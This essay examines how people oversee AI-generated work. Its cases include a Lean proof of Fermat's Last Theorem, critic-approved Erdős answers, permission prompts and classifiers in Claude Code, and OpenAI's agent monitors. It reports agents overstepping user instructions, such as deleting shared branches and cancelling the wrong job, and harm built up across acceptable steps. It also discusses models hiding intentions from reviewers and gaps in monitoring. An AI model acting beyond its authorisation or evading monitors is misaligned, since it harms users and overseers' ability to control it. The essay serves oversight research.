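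In August 2026, a team of Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents worked for about eleven days and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean containing 29,511 theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

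Nobody could realistically have overseen this work by reading the trace, which also contains many mistakes. On the last day, for example, one agent's objection led another to realise that it had approved a false lemma. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that about 7% of the proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from earlier failed attempts. According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics. None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because Lean doesn't rely on an agent's opinion to accept a step.

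The team still had to make sure that Lean had checked the whole proof. Prove2Me, the platform the agents used, compiled each theorem separately, with the theorems it depended on assumed to be true. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one agent told the project's readers to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The next morning, the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform. A day later, it built the whole proof as a single project, which would have failed if the proof had contained a gap or relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside tools then checked the released files. One confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and replayed the entire proof. The other, a separate reimplementation of Lean's core checker, also accepted the proof.

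Someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Lean will accept a proof of any claim about numbers that are both greater than 2 and less than 2, because no such numbers exist. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it takes one line of school algebra. The team also derived the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, from its own version.

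Several theorems inside the proof have the names of famous results, such as Mazur's theorem and Ribet's theorem, but cover only the special cases that the argument needed. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. A mathematician who reused one because of its name could be relying on a general result that Lean never checked.

Statements from current research are harder to translate correctly. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. Two AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11, so a correct proof of any of those 11 statements would have established the wrong result. In 7 other cases, the audit found that the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the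 theorem was false. The audit suggests that models can help check translations, although people reviewed each finding.

The clinic's report has an error of the same kind, a correct calculation of the wrong thing.

### Proofs that only the system's own critic has accepted

Much AI-written mathematics is in ordinary language, which no program can certify. Liu describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, about half of which were unverified at the time. An overseer needs to know how often answers that passed the system's own critic are right.

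In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a system that critiques and revises its own answers, on 700 problems that were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed Aletheia's critic. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

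| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended version of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Fewer than a third of the answers the critic accepted were correct in any sense. The critic may have been better than this suggests, because correct answers to open problems are rare, and a critic that rejects three-quarters of wrong answers can still leave an overseer with mostly wrong ones. Suppose 70 of the 700 answers were correct, and the critic accepted 90% of those and 24% of the wrong ones. It would have accepted 63 correct answers and about 151 wrong ones, which is close to what happened.

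Checking proofs in Lean would not have exposed the 50 answers to unintended versions of a problem, since Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Most of these answers arose because Aletheia lacked information about the database's conventions for technical terms. In another case, it solved a problem exactly as Erdős had written it, but experts found that he had misstated it.

The mathematicians spent less time checking whether the answers were correct than finding out whether each one addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published a solution. Of the 13 answers that passed, 9 were to problems that already had solutions in the literature.

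Expert judgement was not always decisive either. Four of five mathematicians accepted one proof, while the fifth objected that an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team used a proof from another run.

Aletheia did better with newer models and a different set of problems. In early 2026 it attempted ten problems from FirstProof, a collection of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. Aletheia ran twice, and each run answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Feng and colleagues report that most of the experts consulted judged four answers correct in one run and five in the other, or 9 of 12 in total. The paper's headline result is six out of six because it counts the better answer to each problem, which an overseer could choose only after somebody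 had judged both.

*QED* (2026) describes a system that keeps its critic's context separate and makes the generator mark the hardest original steps in each proof. With GPT-5.5, the critic accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. This is encouraging, but a critic that was wrong on 16% of the proofs it accepted would still get 17 in a row right about one time in twenty.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that referees found errors in 13 of 16 AI-written proofs for a second set of FirstProof problems, which were chosen because no leading model could solve them at the time. The count excludes a system whose proofs contained many errors.

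A critic's approval therefore means little until someone has measured how often its approvals are right on similar work. Experts can estimate this by grading a random sample of the answers the critic accepts. A sample of 30 from the Erdős answers would have contained about 20 flawed ones, enough to warn the team before it relied on the rest.

Formal proof can remove much of the work of checking final outputs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, selected in advance for their interest and difficulty, and formally verified every solution. Mathematicians do not have to search those solutions for logical errors, but they still have to work out what ideas the proofs contain.

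## Dividing inspection between the stages

Lean can check only a small part of the work that AI systems do. For everything else, an overseer usually has more outputs than they have time to inspect, so they have to decide which outputs to open, which parts of the trace to read, and whether to look before or after the system acts.

### Which outputs to review

In a hypothetical example, a system drafts 1,000 reports, 100 of them flawed. The critic flags 60 of the flawed drafts along with 90 sound ones, and the generator revises all 150. It repairs 48 of the 60 flawed drafts but breaks 9 of the 90 sound ones, so 21 of the revised reports are flawed (12 + 9). The critic passes the other 850 drafts, including 40 flawed ones.

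| Reports | Number | Flawed | Share flawed | Flaws found in 150 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 150 | 21 | 14% | 21 |
| Passed without revision | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | About 7 |
| All | 1,000 | 61 | 6.1% | About 9 |

The last column assumes that the overseer picks reports at random from each group and notices every flaw in them.

An overseer with time for 150 reviews should start with the revised reports, where they would find three times as many flaws as among the rest. They need the trace to do this, because the finished reports do not show which ones the critic sent back. Without it, they would have to choose from all 1,000 reports and would find about 9 flaws.

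But even after reviewing every revised report, the overseer would have missed 40 of the 61 flaws. About two-thirds of those 40 are in reports that the critic passed.

The best place to inspect also depends on how well revision works. If the generator had repaired 58 of the 60 flawed drafts and broken only 1 of the 90 sound ones, just 3 revised reports (2%) would be flawed, and the overseer would find more flaws among the reports that the critic passed. A developer can estimate these rates on tasks with known answers. The estimates should cover the same number of rounds as the real system, since accuracy changes from round to round.

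### When the overseer and the critic miss the same flaws

The example assumes the overseer catches every flaw. Suppose instead they look for much the same things as the critic, and catch 80% of the flaws in revised reports but only 25% of those in reports the critic passed. In 150 reviews, they would find about 17 flaws among the revised reports and fewer than 2 among the others.

They would also underestimate how often the system produces flawed reports. Finding 2 flaws in 150 reports suggests a rate of about 1%, when the true rate is 4.7%. Reading more reports in the same way would not correct the estimate. A second model may miss the same flaws, because different models often make the same errors. The overseer needs a different kind of check, such as recalculating a figure from the original data.

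### When some flaws do more harm

If flaws differ in the harm they do, the number found is a poor measure of a review's value. A better one is:

value per hour = chance of a flaw × chance of catching it × harm prevented ÷ hours per review

In the original example, a revised report is about three times as likely to be flawed as one the critic passed. If both take equally long to review and reviewers are equally likely to catch a flaw in either, reviewers should check the passed report first only if a flaw in it would do more than about three times as much harm as one in the revised report.

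Suppose 50 of the 850 passed reports set patients' medicine doses, and a flaw in one of these does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary flaw. At the average rate, those 50 reports contain 2 or 3 flaws, which together do about as much harm as 47 ordinary ones. The overseer should review all 50 and use the other 100 reviews for revised reports, even though this will probably find fewer flaws in total.

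### When reviewers miss dangerous mistakes

A person who reviews more work may do it less carefully. An overseer who reads the 150 revised reports closely and catches 80% of the flaws will find about 17, while one who skims all 1,000 and catches 20% will find about 12.

Reviewers can also damage sound work, as participants in He and colleagues' experiment did when they edited good plans. A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws but spoils 2% of sound reports would fix about 17 of the 150 revised reports and spoil about 3. In 150 passed reports, the same reviewer would fix about 6 and spoil about 3, which offsets half the benefit.

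Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence of how badly human review can fail. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request had been changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

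People rejected the dangerous command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier model that judges each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People's rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. People rejected 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A person checking after the classifier would therefore have added very little in this test.

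The testers were not working on their own projects, and a specialist reading one important report would probably do much better. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests for permission with the classifier. Still, the test resembles a common form of oversight, in which a person has to notice one dangerous item among dozens of routine ones.

### Sampling, full review and external checks

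An overseer should review a random sample of the outputs that the critic passed, even when revised outputs yield more flaws per review. In the original example, an overseer who uses 120 reviews on revised reports and 30 on a sample of passed ones would find about 18 flaws instead of 21. However, the overseer would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one flaw that the critic missed.

Finding no flaws in a sample of 30 reports would be weak reassurance, because the flaw rate could still be as high as about 10%, or about 85 of the 850 reports. The sample also has to be random. If the overseer chooses reports that look suspicious, they may find more flaws, but they cannot use the result to estimate how many remain.

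Finding one flaw can also help the overseer find many others. Suppose 10 of the 40 unnoticed flaws come from counting appointments as patients. A sample of 30 passed reports has about a 30% chance of including at least one of these 10, and a sample of 100 has about a 70% chance. Once the overseer knows about the mistake, a short program can check every report for it.

Full review makes sense when there are few outputs, when a single flaw could do serious harm, or when a sample shows that too many outputs are wrong. For example, most of Aletheia's accepted answers to Erdős's problems were wrong.

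Asking people to review everything can backfire, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among OpenAI's own staff. A sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program without asking.

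An external check is better when a fault is easy to test for but hard to notice, or when the overseer and the critic are likely to miss the same things. A computer can count the distinct patients in the clinic's table in less than a second and repeat the count just as accurately for every report. Somebody still has to write the check, test it on faulty work and deal with its false alarms.

### Which stage to inspect

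Once an overseer has chosen an output, they can look for faults at several stages of the work that produced it.

| Stage | Catches | Misses | Cost | How training can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Wrong goals and assumptions | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | Usually minutes | Rewards for approval may favour plans that only look thorough |
| Proposed action | Wrong targets and steps that the user never authorised | Harm that builds up over several acceptable steps | Delays the work | Pressure to finish may favour ways around the check |
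| Drafts and reasoning | Doubts, abandoned options and details that revision removed | Anything the model did not write down | Long to read, with false alarms from abandoned ideas | Rewards for innocent-looking reasoning can hide misbehaviour |
| Critiques | Faults that the critic noticed and described | The critic's blind spots | Short to read, but each claim needs checking | Rewards for correct verdicts alone can reinforce invented faults |
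| Changes between versions | New faults and lost protections | Faults that every version contains | Low for small edits, high for rewrites | Correction can move into the first draft, which leaves less to compare |
| Final output | Faults that will reach the user | Well-presented errors, if the overseer only rereads | High, unless an external check exists | Rewards for approval can make errors more convincing |

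The warning about plans is a prediction from experiments on other kinds of text. The warning about proposed actions draws on Trębacz and colleagues, who say they use a separate reviewer because an agent under pressure to complete a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

Starting with the plan often takes the least effort because many outputs can depend on it. If the system uses the same plan for all 1,000 reports, an overseer who asks whether each row represents one patient can prevent the same error in every report.

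A new model's reasoning can be more or less useful to an overseer than its predecessor's. OpenAI, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, warns that further declines like the one it measured in GPT-6 Astra would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. Overseers who rely on reading the reasoning should retest their method whenever the model changes.

### Actions that cannot be undone

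An overseer can correct a report before anyone acts on it. But once a clinic has posted 240 letters, a critique can only improve the next batch. If an action cannot be undone, the overseer must inspect it before the system carries it out, so the plan and the proposed action matter more than any later critique.

Monitoring an agent as it works satisfies this rule only if the agent has to wait for the result. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop some conversations. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may already be complete when the monitor raises a concern, and stopping the conversation does not reverse it. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

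People seem to read plans more critically than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. However, this does not show that they reject the right plans. Some may prefer another approach, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones.

Approving a plan is also not enough if the plan is vaguer than the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared copy of the project, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another agent, asked to cancel a user's job, chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A plan to delete old branches or cancel a job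 would have looked reasonable.

The overseer therefore needs to see exactly what the action will affect. For the clinic's letters, that means the list of recipients and the final text, because a description such as "write to patients who missed an appointment" would not reveal a wrong address or a patient listed twice.

A series of actions can also cause harm even when each one looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened with a model that could work alone for long periods. The company paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to examine. Before approving an irreversible step, an overseer should check what the earlier steps have been leading to.

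These checks may be practical because irreversible actions seem to be rare. According to Anthropic research quoted by the software company Cosmic, 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible. That would still be 80 in every 10,000, and automated estimates of what can be undone may be wrong.

Developers can reduce the number further by having the agent save a copy of a file before deleting it, or put letters in a queue that somebody releases at the end of the day. A later review can still prevent the harm.

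### How laboratories review actions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions partly by how easily people can inspect them later. The agent can read and search files without review because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since version control (software that records every change) lets people review the edits afterwards. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to the classifier before they run.

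The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something dangerous. When the company included them, along with the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's instructions.

The classifier first runs a quick filter that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower check that re-examines what the filter blocked. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real actions that had gone too far.

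| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check would reduce false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but the classifier would miss more dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

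OpenAI's Auto-review works on a similar principle. Its coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but a separate agent must approve most actions that reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those 7 cases and asked the user in the other 3, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

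Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions in artificial examples of agents exceeding their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security, because it does not detect harm inside the sandbox and a model that hides its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless.

### How OpenAI reviews code and monitors agents

OpenAI also runs an automated reviewer on every code change that its staff propose. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. They favour comments with a high value of:

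P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another half-hour. If the bug would waste ten hours, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above about 7%. If the bug would waste half an hour, the chance has to exceed 75%.

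The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written by itself. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes written by people. The other 64% of Codex's changes are like the 850 reports that the critic passed. They drew no comments, but an unknown number may contain bugs. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee.

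During training, OpenAI instead uses checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. Keeping these checks separate from the reviewer that developers use also reduces the risk that Codex learns to tailor its output to that reviewer.

The reviewer and the generator still use the same model, so they may share blind spots. To look for these, OpenAI compares how often the reviewer finds useful problems in Codex's code and in people's code. So far, the rates are similar, but this comparison leaves out bugs that both the reviewer and the programmer miss. Counting the bugs people find after accepting a change is a better measure, and OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes now need later fixes.

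OpenAI monitors the behaviour of its agents separately. In March 2026, its system reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system intended to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. It has four automated layers:

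- probes that examine a model's internal activity
- a model that reviews behaviour
- an agent that investigates
- a further automated investigation

People then respond to what these layers find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current activity. Recorded incidents include only problems somebody has already noticed, so the audits serve a similar purpose to sampling the reports the critic passed.

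*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026. Coverage matters as much as accuracy. A monitor that catches 90% of the faults in the work it checks, but checks only 80% of the work, will catch 72% of all faults if they are spread evenly. An overseer should ask for both figures before deciding how much of the checking to leave to the monitor.
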